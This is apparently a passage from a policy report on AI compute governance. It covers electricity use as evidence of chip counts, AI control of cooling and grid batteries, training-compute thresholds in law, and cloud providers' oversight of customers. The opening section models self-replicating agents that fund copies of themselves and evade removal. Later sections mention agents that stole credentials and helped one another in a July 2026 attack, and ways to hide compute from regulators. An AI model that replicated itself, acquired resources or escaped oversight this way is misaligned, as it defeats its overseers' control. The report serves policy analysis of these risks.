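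Removing copies early is therefore especially valuable, and a developer can greatly improve an agent's chances by launching many copies at once.

How fast an agent can make copies of itself depends on how much money it has left after paying its running costs. An agent that exactly breaks even can't pay for a copy, so none is left once someone removes it. Suppose that setting up a copy costs $1,000, roughly two days' rent for eight H100s, and that a copy lasts 30 days on average before someone removes it. For the number of copies to grow, each would have to earn more than $1,000 above its running costs in those 30 days. To reach the ratio of 1.2 in the example, each would have to earn $1,200 above those costs.

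The model leaves out several things that work against the agent. Removals are often not independent, because copies may share a provider, a wallet, a stolen password or a closed model. In July 2026 Hugging Face cut off many agents by revoking the credentials they relied on. If there is a 5% chance each month that one action removes every copy, the line has only a 54% chance of surviving a year, however many copies it has. Defenders also learn to recognise copies, which raises r, and the copies compete for the same customers, which lowers s.

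The formula also leaves out factors that would help the agent. A copy could lie dormant with enough money to restart later, or a person could relaunch the agent from a backup after every copy had gone. An agent that changed its methods might also avoid being removed in the way earlier copies were. The formula is most useful for the first weeks, when there are few copies and nobody has organised a response.

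### The weakest premise today

The weakest of the four premises is that an agent can earn more than it costs to run. An agent can already hold cryptocurrency and may be able to buy small amounts of inference with it, and a human accomplice can get the agent past an identity check. But none of the shops has shown that an agent can cover all its costs from ordinary customers for months, and without a surplus it cannot pay for copies of itself.

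An agent with enough savings could survive without regular earnings. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a 2025 BBC headline called a crypto millionaire. At October's price, $1 million would rent eight H100s for about five years. Most such agents depend on meme coins, digital coins whose value comes mainly from online attention, so few can count on such a windfall. An agent could also run on stolen compute without having to cover its costs, but it would have to keep moving as victims discovered it.

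Ordinary earnings could also improve quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, and Fable 5 would need to score about 24% to cover its full budget at the mean project price of $632.60. This assumes clients will still pay that price for work that a model can do for $150.

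## Energy: what AI systems control and what power use reveals

An agent that paid all its own bills would still need someone to supply its electricity. The agents in the shop trials did not control their power supply, but other AI systems do control flows of energy. They adjust the cooling in data centres, trade the output of grid batteries and, more recently, raise and lower a data centre's demand. In the terms used earlier, they allocate power that belongs to someone else.

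Measuring electricity use also helps anyone who wants to oversee compute. Chips cannot run without power, so a power reading is one of the few signs of compute that a government can get without entering a data center.

### Cooling

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators decided whether to follow the advice, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). By August 2018 the system was setting the equipment itself at several data centres, which gave it direct control over some of their electricity use.

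According to Cooling Post, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would change energy use. The system picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The building's own control system checks the chosen actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms in all. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that operators supervise the system and can hand control back to rule-based automation at any time. A chip that gets too hot also slows down and eventually switches off, regardless of the cooling software's settings.

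The amount of power involved is modest. At a PUE of 1.2, everything other than the computers uses about a sixth of a site's electricity, so even cutting that by 40% would reduce the total by less than 7%. A serious mistake in controlling the cooling could still stop the whole site, because the servers cannot run for long without it.

Other firms have followed. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had cut supply fans' energy use by 20% in one of its data-centre regions. EPRI (2026), a non-profit electricity research institute, lists a test in Texas in which an AI platform controls both the computing work and the cooling, so that the site can adjust its power demand to suit the grid.

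### Batteries and the grid

The owner of a large grid battery earns money by charging it when electricity is cheap and selling the power when it is expensive. Wholesale prices can change every five minutes, so owners often leave the bidding to software such as Tesla's Autobidder. The software chooses when to charge and discharge and what price to bid, within the owner's limits on the battery's charge level and how heavily it is used. Other limits apply regardless of what the software chooses. The inverter that connects the battery to the grid has a maximum power, and a separate management system disconnects cells that get too hot or leave their safe voltage range.

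These limits also slow the losses from a trading error. Suppose faulty software charges an empty 100 MW, 200 megawatt-hour battery while the price is $5,000 per megawatt-hour, a level Texas allows in a shortage. The software would spend $1 million in two hours before the battery was full. Knight Capital's router had no such limit. Software that kept buying at high prices and selling at low ones could repeat the loss, but only as fast as the battery can empty and refill.

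Grid operators must match supply and demand from second to second. They use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and the forecasts influence how many power stations they keep ready. The instructions to power stations usually come from an optimisation program with fixed rules rather than a trained model. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, runs such a program about every five minutes to find the cheapest mix of generators that meets demand without overloading a line. Control-room staff can override the result. If a forecast is badly wrong, operators first draw on their reserves. Protective relays disconnect equipment if the current, voltage or frequency goes too far out of range.

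### Cutting a cluster's power on request

Data centres have become large enough for grid operators to want some control over their demand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) cites a prediction that data centres will use 12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 4% in 2024. It also notes that single sites now exceed a gigawatt.

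In May 2025 the company Emerald AI tested whether software alone could reduce a cluster's power use when the grid was under strain. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The local utilities wanted the cluster to use 25% less power for three hours at peak demand, with gradual changes over 15 minutes and no surge afterwards. The software, Emerald Conductor, met these requirements on both test days.

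Conductor could save power by capping the chips' power draw, pausing a job after saving its progress, or giving a job fewer chips. A label on each job set the limits on these changes. Conductor could not change "Flex 0" jobs, while a "Flex 3" job could lose up to half its average speed over three to six hours. In one of the four mixes of work, 14 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs. If all servers drew equal power, the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the total by 25%.

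The trial was small. Its 256 chips draw about 102 kW at their rated 400 watts each, so the saving was at most about 26 kW. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. They had profiled every job beforehand, so Conductor could roughly predict how each would respond, and they measured power at the chips rather than at the building's meter.

A later trial in London was more demanding. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used a 130 kW cluster of 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips. This time the software did not know when jobs would start or finish, and the team used meters on the racks to check the chips' own readings. Over five days, EPRI and the utility National Grid sent 22 requests, some without notice. These contained more than 200 power targets, and the software met them all. In a replay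 of a 2019 lightning strike, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds, or 30 seconds according to T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026). Other cuts, of 10% to 40%, lasted two to ten hours.

Emerald AI and its partners also moved 10% of a language model's live requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois while the Virginia grid was near its winter peak. In Phoenix, they had no way to save power on live requests, because customers expect an immediate answer. Moving requests lets one region save power without making customers wait, as long as the other region has spare chips.

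Both clusters were far smaller than a commercial AI data centre, and larger tests have been slow to arrive. In April 2026, Silicon Valley Power, Santa Clara's utility, announced a pilot of several megawatts. A 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, is meant to test the idea at full scale. S&P Global (2025) reported that it would open in the first half of 2026, but Construction Dive (2026) later put the opening in late 2026. Google has the largest commitment so far. Its contracts with US utilities include 1 GW of demand that it can reduce or shift (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*), though the utilities may rarely call on the full amount.

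Utilities and data centres have not yet agreed on who should have final control over cuts to a site's power use. In Emerald AI's arrangement, the two sides agree in advance on how large, long and frequent the cuts may be, and the data centre sets minimums that protect its critical work. Silicon Valley Power insists on full control of the breaker, the switch that connects the site to the grid, in return for a faster connection and extra capacity. With the breaker, the utility can cut power even if the software fails or the data centre ignores a request.

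Cutting off a data centre's power also carries risks. Construction Dive quotes EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake warning that data centres need a gradual reduction to protect their hardware, and that a gigawatt-scale site going offline at once would cause problems elsewhere on the grid. A similar sudden drop in demand happened without any AI involvement in July 2024, when a power line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 MW of demand to back-up power almost simultaneously. If many sites come to rely on the same control software, one error in it could have the same effect.

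### How many chips a power reading implies

Suppose that the meter at an AI data centre shows an average of 100 MW. The number of accelerators behind it is roughly:

chips = 100 MW ÷ (PUE × full power per chip × share of full power in use)

The full power per chip includes its share of the server and network. It is estimated by doubling the chip's rated power, as in the first section, and dividing by a PUE of 1.2 to remove the cooling. This gives about 1.17 kW for an H100 and 1.67 kW for Nvidia's newer B200, which is rated at 1,000 watts. The table assumes that the site uses 60% or 80% of its full power on average. At lower use, the same power reading implies more chips, because each chip draws less.

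| Chip | PUE | Chips at 80% use | Chips at 60% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.2 | 89,000 | 119,000 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 77,000 | 102,000 |
| B200 | 1.2 | 63,000 | 83,000 |
| B200 | 1.4 | 54,000 | 71,000 |

The same reading could therefore come from 54,000 chips or 119,000. The range in computing power is slightly wider, since a B200 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and might run from 77,000 to 189,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner had filled the site with old A100s, it could hold more than 200,000 of them, each with about a third of an H100's computing power.

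As a rough check, the London cluster's 130 kW works out at 1.35 kW per chip, which is less than the rule of thumb gives even for a B200. If the cluster typically drew 130 kW, not counting the building's cooling, 100 MW would run about 53,000 to 62,000 such chips, near the bottom of the range in the table.

These figures also apply only if the site runs nothing but AI workloads. A building full of ordinary web servers could draw 100 MW without any accelerators. Power readings from individual servers reveal more about the workload, but normally only the operator has them.

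The estimate becomes much more precise if the operator discloses the chip model and the PUE. For H100s at a PUE of 1.2, the range narrows to 89,000–119,000 chips. An inspector could then reject a claim that the site held 40,000, but would not notice if 10,000 were missing.

A momentary power reading is less reliable at a flexible data centre, because the site's power use can fall by 30% in under a minute with every chip still in place. Annual totals largely avoid this problem. Colangelo and colleagues discuss cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year, which would lower a site's annual consumption by only 0.6%.

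### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia wants to use electricity figures to find missing chips. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, data centres would also have to disclose their locations, operators and largest cloud customers. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running.

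Tom's Hardware objects that nobody can count chips accurately from power use alone. Chip models have different power ratings, and chips do not always draw their rated power. An outsider may not know the facility's PUE or how much power the rest of each server uses. Chips can also sit in storage for a long time before being installed. The article concludes that reliable checks would need physical inspections or a way to track individual chips, although it accepts that power figures could expose suspicious gaps.

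If an operator has declared 20,000 H100s, they should draw between 17 and 26 MW on the assumptions in the table. A reading of 5 MW could account for at most 6,000 of them, so inspectors would have good reason to ask where the other 14,000 were. If only 2,000 chips were missing, the site should still draw between 15 and 24 MW, so the meter reading probably wouldn't reveal the loss. A smuggler could also hide a large gap by running other machines, but would have to pay for the electricity.

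Johari has since narrowed the plan. In a written reply reported in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he said data centres would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. A site's meter records the total power used by all its machines, so the power drawn by exempt GPUs could hide the removal of controlled ones. Inspectors would need to know about both kinds for the comparison to work.

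Malaysia also intends to charge data centres for capacity they reserve but do not use. The Vanguard USA quotes Johari's example of a site that reserves 100 MW, uses 50 MW and still pays for the rest. The main aim is to stop operators from reserving power they don't yet need. The charge would also make it more expensive to claim that a half-empty building is full of chips.

Malaysia's government expects to put its planned data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Until then, the country relies on its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and on requirements dating from July 2025 for moving US-made AI chips out of or through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

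Even perfect electricity figures would not reveal whether chips that stay in Malaysia are working for a customer in China over the internet, because they use the same electricity whoever the customer is. The US rule on rented compute addresses this situation. In late November the trade ministry had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable, since operators had not had to disclose them and most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the machines.

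### What images from above add

A government can only get a meter reading from the operator or the utility, but anyone can buy satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images in estimating the power of large AI data centres. The cooling equipment is especially useful because much of it is outdoors and its size depends on how much heat the computers can produce. An analyst can count the fans or chillers, estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimate how much electricity the computers can draw. Images taken over several months also show how far construction has progressed, whatever the company has announced.

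This method measures capacity, since a half-empty building has the same chillers as a full one. It is most useful alongside a meter reading. If a site has cooling for 100 MW and the meter shows 20 MW, either most of the machines are idle or missing, or the site is getting power from somewhere else.

Thermal images can help tell these cases apart. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images of the Colossus site in Memphis, taken from a plane. They showed at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 of the site's 35 turbines were running. Satellites can also take thermal images, but often at lower resolution. Images from the latest Landsat satellites are free, but their thermal sensors record pixels about 100 metres across, so a large data centre covers only a few pixels.

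Small clusters are hard to find by any of these methods. The cluster of 758 H100s described in the first section needs about 1.2 MW and would fit in part of an ordinary building, and its cooling equipment would look normal on a factory.

### Reporting duties and where they begin

Several governments already require data centres or their suppliers to report on energy, mostly to save electricity or keep the grid stable. Because these rules were not designed to track compute, their size thresholds for reporting differ widely.

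EU rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power (about 430 H100s) to report each year on measures including energy use, efficiency, water and waste heat. The public sees only combined figures, and operators do not have to list their accelerators or customers.

The US Energy Information Administration has long collected energy data through general surveys. Utilities report sales by broad type of customer, so a data centre's consumption is included in the commercial or industrial total. In a separate survey, the agency samples commercial buildings and publishes averages. Owners of power plants of 1 MW or more must report on each plant, but only if the plant or the site it serves is connected to the grid.

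A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, covers sites that ask to connect 75 MW or more to the grid. Applicants must disclose their back-up generators. They must also disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. Large sites that connect after 2025 must be ready to reduce their demand when a shortage forces the grid operator, ERCOT, to cut off customers.

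Texas also gives large power users a financial reason to cut back. According to Luxor Technology's *Luxor Energy and Bentaus Complete First AI GPU Response to ERCOT 4CP* (2026), their share of the cost of power lines depends on how much they use in four 15-minute periods, the highest peaks from June to September. Their use during one hour a year can therefore determine a large part of their bill. Luxor, which sells energy services to data centres, reported cutting a GPU to about a quarter of its normal power in under half a second. It tested only one GPU, so the result is only weak evidence of how a full site would perform.

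| Scheme | Where it begins | What happens to the 1.2 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kW of IT power | Its 0.88 MW of IT power counts if it has its own building; in a larger one it is part of the total |
| US survey of power plants | 1 MW of generation with a grid connection | Covered only through a generator of its own |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Far too small, at about a sixtieth of the threshold |
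| Malaysia's plan | No minimum size announced | The operator would declare the H100s, which are subject to US export controls |

The Texas threshold would miss a great deal of compute if it were used for compute oversight. A site just below its 75 MW limit could hold about 47,000 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the first section, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days and 10²⁶ in about two months. The EU threshold is low enough to cover clusters that would need almost two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

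On-site generation can defeat any check that relies on the grid. If a 100 MW data centre generates 80 MW itself, the utility's meter shows 20 MW, which suggests 11,000 to 24,000 chips instead of 54,000 to 119,000. If it generates all its power and has no grid connection, the utility has no reading. The EU scheme avoids most of this problem because its threshold depends on the computers' power demand, wherever the electricity comes from.

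A gas plant for a very large site, such as the 700 MW one that Meta planned next to Prometheus, is hard to hide. It needs permits and a pipeline, and its heat shows up in thermal images. The 1.2 MW cluster could run on one or two generators like those many hospitals and offices keep for emergencies. On diesel, it would burn roughly 7,500 litres a day and need a tanker delivery every few days. A gas connection would be less visible from outside, but the supplier would still meter the gas.

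## Why oversight starts with compute, and where thresholds are set

Electricity and gas meters give only a rough idea of how many chips a site holds. Instead of chips, a government could track the data that AI developers use, the researchers they hire or the money they spend. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for focusing on chips. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to oversee than any other input to an AI model.

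### Four properties of compute

Large amounts of compute are easy to detect, unlike datasets and algorithms, which are files that someone can move without being noticed. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 MW before cooling. It also needs a large building, permits and a power supply. The largest site now has about 50 times that much power, so the biggest clusters have become harder to hide.

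Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can copy them and the owner cannot recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Hackers can use other people's chips for a while, but the owner can cut off their access after noticing, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

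Compute is easy to quantify, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and differ between fields.

Finally, very few firms make advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other firms' designs. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. A government that can influence a few firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

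Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

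They do not include money in their ratings. Money is even easier to count than chips, and banks can freeze it, although an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet may not need a bank. But money comes from many sources and can buy almost anything, so no one can connect a $19 million payment to AI without knowing that the recipient rents out chips.

The argument concerns industrial-scale training by companies and states. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small amounts of compute alone, partly to protect privacy. They also expect governments to regulate how people use AI, but give two reasons why that alone would not be enough. Running one copy of a model takes so little compute that nobody could reliably find every copy. A model run on a small scale can also do large-scale harm, for example by designing a pathogen or a computer virus that then spreads.

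### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as an "initial filter" to pick out the models worth examining. Regulators and developers should then test those models, and the results should determine which safeguards the models need.

A threshold cannot replace the tests because training compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute usually lowers a model's loss (a measure of its errors on the training task), lower loss usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and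 how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore advises against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Regulators have good reasons to start with compute, even though it is a crude measure. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they begin, but nobody can test a model until it exists. The estimate takes little effort, and a compute provider can check it without seeing the model or its data. Developers also have little to gain from using less compute to stay under the threshold, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. EU law uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their wider risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

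### How to count a training run

One way to count FLOP starts from the model. For each token of training text, the program does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

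The other method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier calculation for the cluster of 758 H100s. It suits a provider that can see the machines but not the model. It is less exact, because the provider has to estimate how much of the chips' capacity was used.

It is harder to decide which computing work should count towards a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial training run. They note that fine-tuning, which adapts a model afterwards, usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That argument is weaker now, because developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning since late 2024.

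Lawmakers have chosen broader definitions. The EU AI Act's explanatory text mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model, but does not mention synthetic data. None of the thresholds counts the compute customers use to run the finished model.

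Unlike the TPP measure in US export controls, these laws don't adjust the operation count for the bit length of the numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold in half the chip-hours.

### The thresholds in law

In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The federal government has since revoked the order, but three states have adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

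| Law | Training compute | Who has the heaviest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Every provider of such a model | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

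The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has an equivalent capability or impact.

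A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this normally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the model has systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 758 H100s would take about 129 days to reach that.

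New York's legislature first passed a different test, which covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At October's rental price and 40% efficiency, 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million with 16-bit numbers but only $96 million with 8-bit ones, so the test could have exempted an 8-bit run while covering a 16-bit run of the same size. JD Supra reports that the original text also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, which does not mention distillation.

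The state laws spare small firms the heaviest duties, and they measure size by revenue. But a start-up could raise $190 million from investors and train a model above the compute threshold before it had any customers. In Illinois, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety framework or an independent audit.

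The duties cover some of the behaviour that agents showed in July 2026, but only in severe cases. Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Either counts only if the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. If the law had been in force, OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

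### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁵ after about 27 months (17 to 47 months across the range of halving times).

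The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so it may not describe current progress. It may also overstate how much small developers gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

Defenders of thresholds reply that large developers benefit from better methods too. New abilities should therefore still appear first in the largest models, which gives regulators time to study them before smaller developers catch up. This helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, because a fixed threshold does not catch later models that reach the same abilities with less compute. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler note that there are also reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models just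 above it pose little danger. They favour regular reviews and, in time, additional criteria such as the number of users.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces these findings.

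### Ability that comes after training

A finished model can improve without any more training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more compute to answer each question, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.
- Systems gain comes from tools, better instructions or several agents working together.
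- Asset gain comes from something that the developer does not have, such as classified data or special equipment.

Inference gain can help a weaker model match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also report that one method of combining repeated attempts let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

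Improvements after pre-training could let a model below a compute threshold perform like one above it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The usual reply is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an early AI agent that found a previously unknown software flaw, combined a strong model with tools such as a code browser. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains the key point of control in cases like this. But as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results with them, even if the best results still require the newest model.

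Extra inference also costs money on every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. Extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training in a chatbot with millions of users, but it could be a good one for someone who needs a single valuable result, such as a way into a bank's computers.

### Many sites and many copies

A developer could also spread a training run over many smaller sites, which Sastry and colleagues concede would make large runs harder to detect. If 47,000 H100s together draw 75 MW, dividing them evenly among ten sites would reduce the draw to 7.5 MW per site. A legal threshold would still apply, because the total FLOP is the same wherever the chips are, but regulators would lose an easy way to catch a developer that fails to report.

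So far, training runs across ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the formula above, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The run is two years old, so the gap has probably narrowed. A large developer with fast private links between its own data centres faces fewer obstacles, but these data centres are easier to find.

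Copying is a more fundamental problem, since a finished model is a set of files. If a developer publishes the parameters, or a thief steals them, the new holder has the trained model without using the compute needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to oversee development early, before anyone can copy the model. Requiring developers to protect parameters against theft fits that approach. The only good time to test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities is before release, because nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

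### Agents that need only a few chips

None of these thresholds would detect an agent gathering resources, because running a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training it took. A server with eight H100s, running all year at 40% of peak speed, would do about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the US states' threshold. An agent would probably need far less. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 200 billion operations per token, so writing 30 tokens a second all year would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Even if reading its inputs took ten times as much compute as writing, the total would be less than a forty-thousandth of the threshold.

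Detection fails for small deployments because nobody could pick out a single server in thermal images or a utility's records. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance works less well for these deployments, though it could still reveal who has the most compute for inference.

Two safeguards partly answer this objection. Developers have to test a model above the threshold, so they could learn before customers use it in agents that it tends to take resources. The developer of a closed model can also refuse to serve an agent that misbehaves. The testing requirement does not cover models trained below the threshold, and the second safeguard is lost when a model is open-weight.

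An agent that grows will eventually become more visible. A hundred copies, each on its own eight-chip server, would use 800 H100s, slightly more than the 758-chip cluster. But if the agent rented each server from a different provider, no provider would see more than eight chips. Providers would have to check who their customers are and compare records to detect the growth.

### Proposals for governing inference

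Goemans and colleagues want to keep the existing rules for models and add others. Companies that build a powerful product, such as a coding agent, on someone else's model would test the product themselves. Regulators would also look at how whole companies manage risk, and could require some of them to register or obtain authorisation. Agents would have identifiers and limits on what they can access, and researchers would test how groups of agents behave. Cloud providers might watch for suspicious customers or unusual bursts of inference, though nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is practical or legal.

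Most of the team work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other firms took on some of the responsibility for risk. The proposal for group tests still looks well founded after the July incident, in which agents spread the attack by copying and helping one another. Identifiers would help trace agents whose operators follow the rules, but an agent running on a stolen account could leave its identifier out.

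*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. It rates the technology needed for 15 of them as already in commercial use at a major provider. The rating doesn't cover whether the technology would withstand someone trying to defeat it, which Ansari judges separately. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five.

The results are much weaker against determined opponents. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls outside it may survive. The ratings also assume that a commercial provider serves the model, and many of the methods are less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. A self-sustaining agent running an open-weight model on a rented server would likewise be both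 the model's operator and its user, so the company renting out the server would be the only outside party that could apply a control.

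## What cloud providers can learn about customers and workloads

A company that rents out servers can act against a misbehaving customer or program only if it notices one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers already collect much of the information they would need, and that governments could rely on them much as they rely on banks to spot laundered money. They propose four roles for providers:

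- Securing systems: protecting models, data and machines against theft and attack.
- Keeping records: storing information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can consult it later.
- Verifying activity: checking who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared.
- Enforcing rules: restricting or cutting off customers who break them.

Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and account suspension highly feasible, because providers already do both. They think good security at both the provider and its customer would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Verification is less settled, because a provider can find out who a customer is and roughly what the machines are doing, but its contracts, and sometimes its technology, prevent it from looking at the customer's code or data.

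| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, device, time and place of access | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours in use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, with some loss of performance |
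| Server readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, with some loss of performance |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

This picture comes from providers' published policies and from interviews that ended in February 2024, so some providers may collect more today.

A provider normally can't tell which model a customer is running, what data went into it or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. The provider can close an account, but it can't block a particular model across all accounts, because it doesn't know which accounts are running it.

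How much a provider can measure also depends on what it rents out. Often the provider runs its own management software underneath the customer's and can take measurements there. A customer who rents a "bare metal" server controls all the software on it, so the provider can measure little more than network traffic and power use. A colocation operator, which rents out space for customers' own servers, may have only an electricity meter reading.

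### Checking the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the checks that banks make on their clients for use by compute providers. The scheme covers only customers who use about as much compute as it took to train the largest current models, which in 2023 meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The threshold is a total number of operations, which a provider can work out without seeing the customer's data because it bills by the chip-hour and knows how fast its chips are.

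At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for the 758-chip cluster, one H100 does this much in an hour:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

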